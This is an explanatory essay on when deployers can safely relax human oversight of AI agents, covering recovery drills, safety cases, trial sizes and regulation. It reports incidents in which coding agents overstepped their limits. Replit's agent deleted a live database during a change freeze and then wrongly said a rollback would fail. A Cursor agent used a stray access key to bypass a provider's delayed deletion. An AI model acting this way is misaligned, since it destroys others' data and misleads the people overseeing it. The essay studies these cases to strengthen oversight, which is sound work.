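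There is little research on these methods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes. Even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment. The survey counted research papers, not products, but it suggests that deployers will have to build and test many of these methods themselves.

### Two deleted databases

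In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

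The second deletion, in April 2026, hit PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a login problem. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the live database and the backups kept with it disappeared in about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

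Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access key on the disk. The agent used the key to call an older interface that carried out deletions immediately. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway's first replies suggested that it could not recover the data. But Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, and restored the database within about half an hour after its chief executive spoke to the founder of PocketOS. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions and to the backups.

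PocketOS had a staging environment, backups and a provider that delayed deletions, but an agent with a single access key got past all three. The data survived in copies that the key could not reach. In both incidents the data seemed lost but were not, and the people affected learned this only by trying to recover them. A company can make the opposite mistake of relying on a backup that doesn't work, so it should test its backups before it needs them.

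### Testing recovery with drills

A recovery drill can follow these steps:

1. Staff make a test copy of the system and record exactly what it contains.
2. Someone plants a realistic error, such as a deleted table or a batch of wrong refunds, without telling the people who will repair it.
3. Those people restore the system with only the tools, access and contacts they would have on an ordinary night.
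4. Someone compares the result with the original record and measures the share restored, the time from error to working service and the staff hours spent. They also list whatever remains wrong, such as messages already sent.

The time it takes to undo a mistake should include finding the right person to fix it. PocketOS waited more than a day for a repair that took Railway half an hour, so most of the delay apparently came before the repair began.

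A company can't realistically practise recovering from some errors. It can practise asking the bank to recall a payment, but the reply from a test account doesn't show whether a stranger would return the money. To judge that, the company needs records of past recalls, its own or its bank's.

The staff should agree beforehand on what counts as a good repair. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of plans for repairing harm that an agent had caused. They generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, so two managers could easily judge the same drill differently.

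Recovery rates also don't transfer from one kind of work to another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed recorded runs, cut them off at various points and tested whether the known correct repair still worked from there. The recoverable share ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom tasks. The coding figure is surprisingly low for work that people usually consider easy to undo. One likely reason is that the test applied the repair on top of the agent's changes, whereas a programmer would often reverse them first.

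### Can the agent repair its own mistakes?

An agent could restore the earlier state itself, but Bang, Park and colleagues found in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) that agents seldom try. They put agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard into a faulty state and let them continue. The strongest open-source model restored the earlier state in less than 1% of cases. Explicitly telling agents to return to a particular state raised recovery rates by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents had some of the skill but did not use it unprompted.

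Adding recovery had only a small effect on whole jobs. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered the open-source model EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6%. Bang and colleagues conclude that weak recovery can make matters worse. This is plausible, but each figure comes from only two runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

A deployer that wants an agent to do repairs should compare repairing with leaving things alone. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) does this by running both options from the same starting state. This shows which jobs the repair saved and which it spoiled, whereas an average success rate would hide the spoiled ones.

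### The payment again

In the earlier example, an uncaught error sent $20,000 to the wrong account and the money could not be recovered, so the agent needed a success rate of about 99.6% before it was worth removing the supervisor. If the company can recover 95% of wrong payments, the average loss per error falls to $1,000 and the required success rate falls to about 91%. The table shows how the required rate changes with the share recovered.

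| Wrong payments recovered | Average loss from an uncaught error | Success rate needed to remove the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 99.6% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 99.2% |
| 80% | $4,000 | 97.9% |
| 90% | $2,000 | 95.7% |
| 95% | $1,000 | 91.2% |
| 99% | $200 | 44% |

Recovering half of the wrong payments barely lowers the success rate the agent needs, because the remaining loss is still large compared with the $25 cost of supervision. Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of recovery, which are also the hardest to prove. A company that recovers 19 payments in 20 drills has measured a 95% recovery rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 99%. If the true rate were 76%, the agent would need a success rate of about 98%.

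The agent in the example succeeds 80% of the time, so it would still need a supervisor at a 95% recovery rate. With a supervisor, it would cost about $54 per payment, slightly more than the $50 a person would cost.

Recovery depends on noticing the error, even if only afterwards. The morning comparison of payments with invoices came too late to prevent a loss, but the company can use it to identify which payments to recall. If the comparison finds 95% of the wrong payments and the bank gets back 90% of those, the company recovers 85.5% of all the wrong payments. The required success rate is then about 97%.

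The share recovered can also depend on why the payment was wrong. An honest supplier who receives a payment meant for someone else will usually return it, but a fraudster who sent a false invoice will not. If the agent's few remaining mistakes are mostly payments to fraudsters, the company will recover a much smaller share than its past average suggests.

### How much, how far and for whom

Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in a second trial of Anthropic's vending-machine agent, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, the agent gave away a games console and lost over $1,000. A gift is hard to take back, but a newspaper can absorb the cost. The deletion at PocketOS turned out to be reversible, yet it still disrupted rental companies for 30 hours.

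A deployer should estimate the largest possible loss from what the agent's access would let it do, rather than from the size of its assignment. PocketOS had given Cursor a routine task in a test environment. The task alone suggested that a mistake would do almost no harm, but the estimate should have covered the whole business because there was an access key on the disk.

Errors can also spread beyond the deployer's reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. Suppose an agent publishes a price list with a misplaced decimal point, and customers' purchasing agents place orders within minutes. The seller can correct the list, but it can't reverse the orders in its customers' systems or the promises those customers have made to others.

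The deployer may not bear most of the loss. The rental businesses using PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while the system ran on a three-month-old backup, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A deployer that counts only its own repair bill and lost sales will underestimate L and remove supervision earlier than the people who depend on it would want.

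### The same mistake a hundred times

Small risks add up because agents take so many actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent system that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 80 irreversible ones. If it got 1% of those wrong, it would make nearly 300 irreversible mistakes a year.

Those mistakes may not be spread evenly over the year. Wang and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to share errors. The copies have the same training and often the same instructions, so an invoice layout that misleads one will probably mislead the others. In METR's tests, GPT-5 often passed or failed every attempt at a task, which also suggests that copies share errors.

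Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each copy makes one payment a day, and each payment has a 1% chance of a $1,000 error. If the errors are independent, the company averages one wrong payment a day and sees five or more about once in 300 days. If the copies always fail together, all 100 payments are wrong on about one day in 100, and none are wrong on the other days. The average loss is $1,000 a day in both cases, but the company loses $100,000 at a time when the copies fail together.

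Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. People are more likely to notice a hundred wrong payments than one, but a mass failure can overwhelm the recovery process. If each recall takes a clerk two hours, 100 recalls take five working weeks, and some recipients may have spent the money by then. A recovery rate measured on single errors is therefore too optimistic for a mass failure, so at least one drill should involve a large batch.

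### Losses a company cannot survive

The condition for removing supervision compares averages, so it can mislead a company that could not survive its worst month.

Suppose removing a supervisor saves a small company $2,000 a month but creates a 0.5% chance each month of an error that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a month, so the company comes out $1,000 a month ahead on average. But if it has only $150,000 in reserve, it also has about a one in six chance of going bankrupt within three years.

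Companies will rarely discover a risk like this from experience in time. By the arithmetic used earlier for a 99% success rate, the company would need about 600 months, or 50 years, without such an error to show that the monthly chance is below 0.5%. Instead, it has to look at what the agent can reach to work out how large the loss could be, and decide whether it could survive that loss before comparing averages.

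A company that could not survive the largest loss an agent might cause can insure against that loss or make it impossible. For example, it could pay suppliers from a separate account with a daily limit of $40,000 and check the payments every morning before releasing the next day's money. It could then lose at most $40,000 before anyone checked, whether one payment went wrong or every copy of the agent made the same mistake. The bank has to enforce the limit, and the agent must not have an access key that lets it change the limit or use another account.

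## How can a deployer build a case for more independence?

The company with the capped payment account has limited what its agent could lose, but it still has to decide whether a person should approve each payment. To remove that approval step, it needs an argument that its managers, auditors and customers can check. Engineers in safety-critical industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the claim is specific to that context, evidence about payments to known suppliers does not support a claim about payments to new ones.

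A deployer can build such a case in seven steps:

1. Define the job, the limits on what the agent can do, and the claim to be justified.
2. Use time horizons to screen out agents that are unlikely to manage the job.
3. Run the agent in parallel with people, so that only the people's work takes effect.
4. Let the agent do the real work, with a person approving each action.
5. Measure success, detection and recovery on the deployer's own tasks.
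6. Remove one kind of oversight and keep the others.
7. Restore that oversight when a trigger agreed beforehand occurs.

### Trying the agent out

The company might claim that its payment agent can pay invoices of up to $20,000 to suppliers on the company's list, from the account with the $40,000 daily limit, without anyone approving the payments first. Software should enforce every limit in that claim. Safin and Balta call one way of doing this "tool fencing" (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). The payment tool itself refuses any payee not on the list, so the company needs no evidence that the agent would respect the list.

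An autonomy case needs evidence if its claim relies on the agent's own behaviour. Feng and colleagues suggest that it could become part of a safety case, for example by showing that an agent will consult its user before acting in a high-stakes setting.

A company can use a horizon to rule out some agents without a trial. If the agent has to operate the accounting program by looking at the screen, its predicted failure rate is 17% to 34%, so the company can reject it. If the agent has a tool that takes an account number and an amount, the 16-hour curve predicts a failure rate of about 0.5%. The company can accept at most 0.42% (the 99.6% success rate is rounded), but the curve is too rough at this task length to reject an agent over so small a difference, so this version is worth a trial.

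In a parallel run, often called a shadow run, a clerk and the agent process the same invoices, and only the clerk's payments go out. Someone has to examine every disagreement, because the clerk will sometimes be wrong. The two may also agree and both be wrong, for example by accepting the same forged invoice, so the company should mix in some forgeries of its own.

A shadow run can expose a bad agent quickly. If the agent makes four mistakes in 200 invoices, the company can stop the trial, because an agent at the 0.42% limit would make that many or more only about 1% of the time. But a shadow run doesn't show what happens after the agent acts, such as the bank rejecting a transfer. Weber and Taneja propose following it with a live comparison, in which the old and new versions both handle real work. If the new version is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, a person decides whether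 to adopt it. They have tested only parts of this process.

When the agent starts making real payments under approval, the company should record what the agent first proposed. If the supervisor corrects an account number, the right supplier gets the money, but the agent still failed. Approvals are weak evidence of success, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers let through, so the company should check each payment against its invoice afterwards. It can also plant errors and hold recovery drills while the supervisor is still there in case something goes wrong.

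### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent makes n payments without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%. For small f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, which gives

f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 100 clean payments, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. To bring the bound down to 0.42%, the company needs about 715 clean payments, or a little over seven weeks' work at 20 payments a day.

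The number falls steeply if an uncaught error costs less. The table keeps the other figures from the payment example.

| Average loss from an uncaught error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.42% | about 715 |
| $4,000 | 2.1% | about 140 |
| $1,000 | 8.8% | 33 |
| $300 | 33% | 8 |

A company that can recover 95% of the money from wrong payments moves from the first row to the third, so improving recovery may be a faster route to independence than further testing. These small numbers of runs are enough only for comparing average costs, because 33 runs would probably not reveal a rare and disastrous error.

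The company will usually need more than 715 payments because its reviewers won't find every failure. If they find 90%, the company needs nearly 800 apparently clean payments to support the same claim. The detection rate of its automatic checks is also uncertain, because if they caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 39% instead of 60%. At 39%, supervision would be worth more, and the company would need over 1,200 clean payments to justify removing it.

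A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong is four times better than it needs to be, but it would still make at least one mistake in 715 payments slightly more than half the time. The company could allow for this by planning a longer trial. A trial that permits one mistake needs about 1,135 payments, and the same agent would pass it about 69% of the time.

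A deployer has to choose the length of the trial and the number of failures allowed before the trial starts. If it restarts the count after each failure, even an inadequate agent will eventually produce 715 clean payments in a row. Testing many agents causes a similar problem. If ten agents are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. Weber and Taneja adjust for this when they test candidates in batches.

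### Failures that come together

The 3/n calculation assumes that runs fail independently of each other. Suppose the 715 payments went to 65 suppliers, 11 each, and the agent either always or never reads a particular supplier's invoices correctly. The company then has only 65 independent results, and its upper bound is about 4.6%, eleven times the limit. If results for the same supplier are only partly correlated, the bound lies between the figures for 65 and 715 independent results.

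Repeating a task adds even less evidence when the agent runs a fixed script. Weber and Taneja sent 456 inputs through their scripted system five times each, and every repeat gave the same result. Those 2,280 calls count as at most 456 independent tests, because a script that misreads an input once will misread it every time. Weber and Taneja see this consistency as an advantage for auditors, but acknowledge that it applies to errors too.

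A deployer can get closer to independent runs by spreading the trial over different suppliers, amounts, currencies and weeks, and by counting the groups as well as the payments. It should still expect surprises from shared causes that didn't arise during the trial, such as a change in the bank's form that misleads every copy of the agent on the same morning. The daily limit on the account protects against these surprises in a way that more error-free runs under the old form would not.

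### Removing one check at a time

The payment agent may work under several checks: approval before each payment, an automatic comparison with the invoice, a review the next morning, and the daily limit. If the company dropped the approvals and the morning review together and wrong payments tripled, it would not know which of the two had been stopping them. Each check's detection rate is also measured while the other checks are in place. Reviewers who know that a supervisor has already approved a payment may look at it less carefully, so their detection rate could change once the approvals end.

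The company can start with small payments, where a mistake costs least. After a few dozen varied runs without errors, it might drop approval for payments under $1,000 and keep it for larger ones until the longer trial ends. The smaller payments would go through sooner, and the company would learn how well the remaining checks work without approval.

Safin and Balta describe a public organisation that removed an approval step in this way. Its agent receives documents, emails and receipts, decides which department should handle each one, and emails that department a summary. At first, an expert had to approve the department, the summary and a written justification before the email went out. As accuracy improved, the organisation dropped this approval for most items, and an expert now sees only those for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The agent still writes a justification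 for every item, so auditors can reconstruct decisions that nobody reviewed at the time.

The design seems sensible, but Safin and Balta give no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether accuracy was high enough. A confidence threshold also lets through items that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because the staff who receive them can correct a mistake. That works for a receipt sent to the wrong department, but less well for a medical document, which the wrong person may already have read.

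### Deciding when to restore oversight

It should be easier to restore oversight than to remove it. In Weber and Taneja's design, a person must authorise any increase in what runs unattended, but the system can reduce it without permission. Triggers for a reduction include a blocked action, a lasting difference between the scripted and reasoning versions, and a change in how often the safeguards activate. The design also keeps comparing the two versions on a sample of live work, and uses part of the savings to do so.

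A deployer can use the failure rates it expects to set triggers for bringing supervision back. Suppose a company stops supervising an agent's draft code changes because it expects 20% of them to be faulty, and reviewers check a random 50 each month. If the true rate is 20%, they would find 16 or more faulty changes in about 3% of months. Sixteen in 50 is also close to the one-third failure rate at which supervision becomes worthwhile, so it is a natural trigger.

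The company should act after far fewer mistakes with payments, because waiting for a sample of errors at $20,000 each would be too expensive. At the highest acceptable failure rate, with automatic checks catching 60% of errors, it should expect about one uncaught wrong payment in 600. After a single one, it should restore approval until someone finds the cause. Two in a week of 100 payments would happen only about 1% of the time if the original estimate were right, so the company should then withdraw its claim and start a new trial.

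Someone also has to be available to respond when the trigger goes off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A deployer could use the same default, so that payments stop if nobody answers an alert.

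### New models, tools and tasks

A clean record describes one model, with one set of instructions and tools, on one mix of tasks. If the supplier replaces the model, the new version may be better on average and still misread an invoice that the old one handled correctly. Weber and Taneja treat a change of underlying model as a reason to demote a script, because their earlier comparisons used the old model as the reference. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates also lapse after such changes, but they would allow a quicker review for minor updates.

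Safin and Balta rightly observe that a more capable model may need less oversight if its error rate falls below the level at which human correction is necessary. A deployer should measure that error rate before reducing oversight, as OpenAI's experience shows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in ways the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

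A new tool changes both the damage an agent can do and the ways it may fail. An agent that has made 715 payments without error has no record with a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details, and one wrong edit could misdirect every later payment to a supplier.

An agent's failure rate can rise without any change to the agent if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of domestic payments and 3% of foreign ones. If 5% of payments go abroad, the overall failure rate is about 0.25%, which is acceptable. If the company wins business overseas and the share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 0.68%, which is too high. The company should track the share of each type of payment and run new tests when it shifts substantially.

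To re-test the agent with a new model, the company can replay saved invoices whose correct payments it already knows and see within hours whether the model gets them wrong. It should keep some of these invoices away from whoever adjusts the agent, because an agent tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. Weber and Taneja hold back about a quarter of their reference cases for this reason. Because the saved invoices are old, the company should also do a short shadow run on current work.

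### ExxonMobil's data agent

ExxonMobil made this kind of decision for its drilling-data system, which it rates C4 but runs at A3. When a user asks the system to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents. One finds the gap, another works out the cause from the logs, and another starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent only C3, but the combined system reaches C4 because it pursues a broad goal through several steps.

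That rating would permit A4, where people do not approve individual steps. The company chose A3 because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other systems, cause unnoticed errors, or waste computing power.

Besides the checkable output, several features support A3 over the more cautious A2, where the system would only recommend repairs. The designers limited each specialised agent to three or four reasoning steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. The software also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a step, and keeps a record that nobody can alter.

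Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs as reversible, which seems to conflict with the danger of corrupted data. Both can be true if staff can undo a repair but not everything other systems did with the bad data in the meantime. A recovery drill should therefore include those systems and measure how long a corrupted batch takes to reach them.

An organisation could start such a system at A2, improve its ability to undo repairs, and then move to A3, returning to A2 if conditions changed. Zheng and colleagues do not say what error rate or drill result would justify the move. They also write that ExxonMobil is not prepared to accept A4 for a platform this important "regardless of the agent's technical capabilities", so a better horizon would not change the decision. It is unclear whether a long record of safe repairs would.

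The system would be unusually well suited to a case based on measurements, because engineers could remove data they already have, let the agent repair the gap in a copy of the platform, and compare the result with the original. They could repeat this for hundreds of different gaps and count how many faulty repairs the supervisor and the automatic checks caught. A reasonable first step would then be to stop requiring approval for small repairs to data that no other system uses.

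### What rules and proposals require

At an international conference on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes backed the principle that agents should earn independence through demonstrated performance. If an agent proves reliable, deployers can relax approval requirements, and how much depends on how risky and reversible its actions are. This is similar to the procedure above, but it doesn't specify how many runs count as proof.

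Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is stricter about certain actions. It advises organisations to define points at which a person must approve what the agent does, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. These categories depend on the action, so an irreversible payment would still need approval under the framework even if the agent had a good record. The company could make the payment reversible, for instance by holding it for a day. The framework also says organisations should keep checking after deployment that the agent works as intended.

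Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can monitor and stop them, and disregard or reverse their output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

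Article 14 probably would not cover an agent that pays suppliers. If it did cover a system, the company could still stop approving each action, since the article does not generally require that. But the company could not remove people's ability to intervene, however good the system's record. At Feng and colleagues' Level 5, a user has only a log and an off-switch, which would be hard to reconcile with the article's requirement that people can override individual outputs.

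In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run that trains a frontier model through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to analyse with the rigour used in aviation or nuclear power.

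Under OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, several senior managers would review the documentation for a training run, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety argument and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers.

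| | Applies to | Can a good record end approval of each action? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore conference | AI agents | Yes, depending on risk and reversibility | Shared advice |
| Singapore's government framework | AI agents | Not for the categories of action it names | Government guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Usually, but people must still be able to step in | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
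| OpenAI's September proposal | Training of frontier models | Not addressed; reviewers decide whether training continues | A company's proposal |

An ordinary deployer could easily copy the veto. Because the team that wants to drop approvals gains from a favourable reading of the evidence, someone who doesn't gain should be able to refuse, such as the finance manager who would have to explain a missing $20,000.

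### Is the evidence worth its price?

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The extra computing would cost the payment company little. If its agent used $2 of computing per payment, similar monitoring would add 40 cents, compared with $25 for a supervisor.

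Much of the trial also uses payments that the company has to make anyway. The main extra costs are the shadow run, the planted errors and the drills, which may not be worth it for a small job. A firm with 20 payments a month would need about three years to collect 715, and could instead keep spending $500 a month on supervision.

A more serious objection is that building the case is slow. OpenAI concedes that its own requirements slow the release of new models. A deployer can shorten the wait by reducing the possible loss, as the table of clean runs shows, and by granting independence for small payments first. Even without those measures, a seven-week trial for a $20,000 payment is not long compared with the time most firms take to trust a new employee with the same authority.

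A careful deployer's competitors may drop supervision too early. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind. OpenAI would also benefit from rules that bound its rivals, but the problem is real. In the payment example, a rival that drops supervision too early saves $25 a payment but bears its own $20,000 losses, so it loses money by rushing. If customers bear the losses, as PocketOS's customers did for a time, rushing can be profitable, and a careful firm may need shared rules or liability to avoid being undercut.

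The hardest objection is that models change faster than evidence accumulates. At 100 payments a month, 715 payments take about seven months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. A company can stay on the tested version for as long as the supplier offers it, even if a newer one has a longer horizon. When it switches models, it can reuse the invoices, forgeries and drills from the first trial, but it should plant new errors because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The daily limit and the bank's recall procedure work the same way under any model.

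For some jobs this will not be enough, because the deployer handles too few cases to finish a trial before the next change. Companies that use the same agent could pool their records, but each would still have to measure how well its own checks and recovery work. A company that cannot do this should keep the approvals or find a way to reduce the harm from the agent's mistakes.
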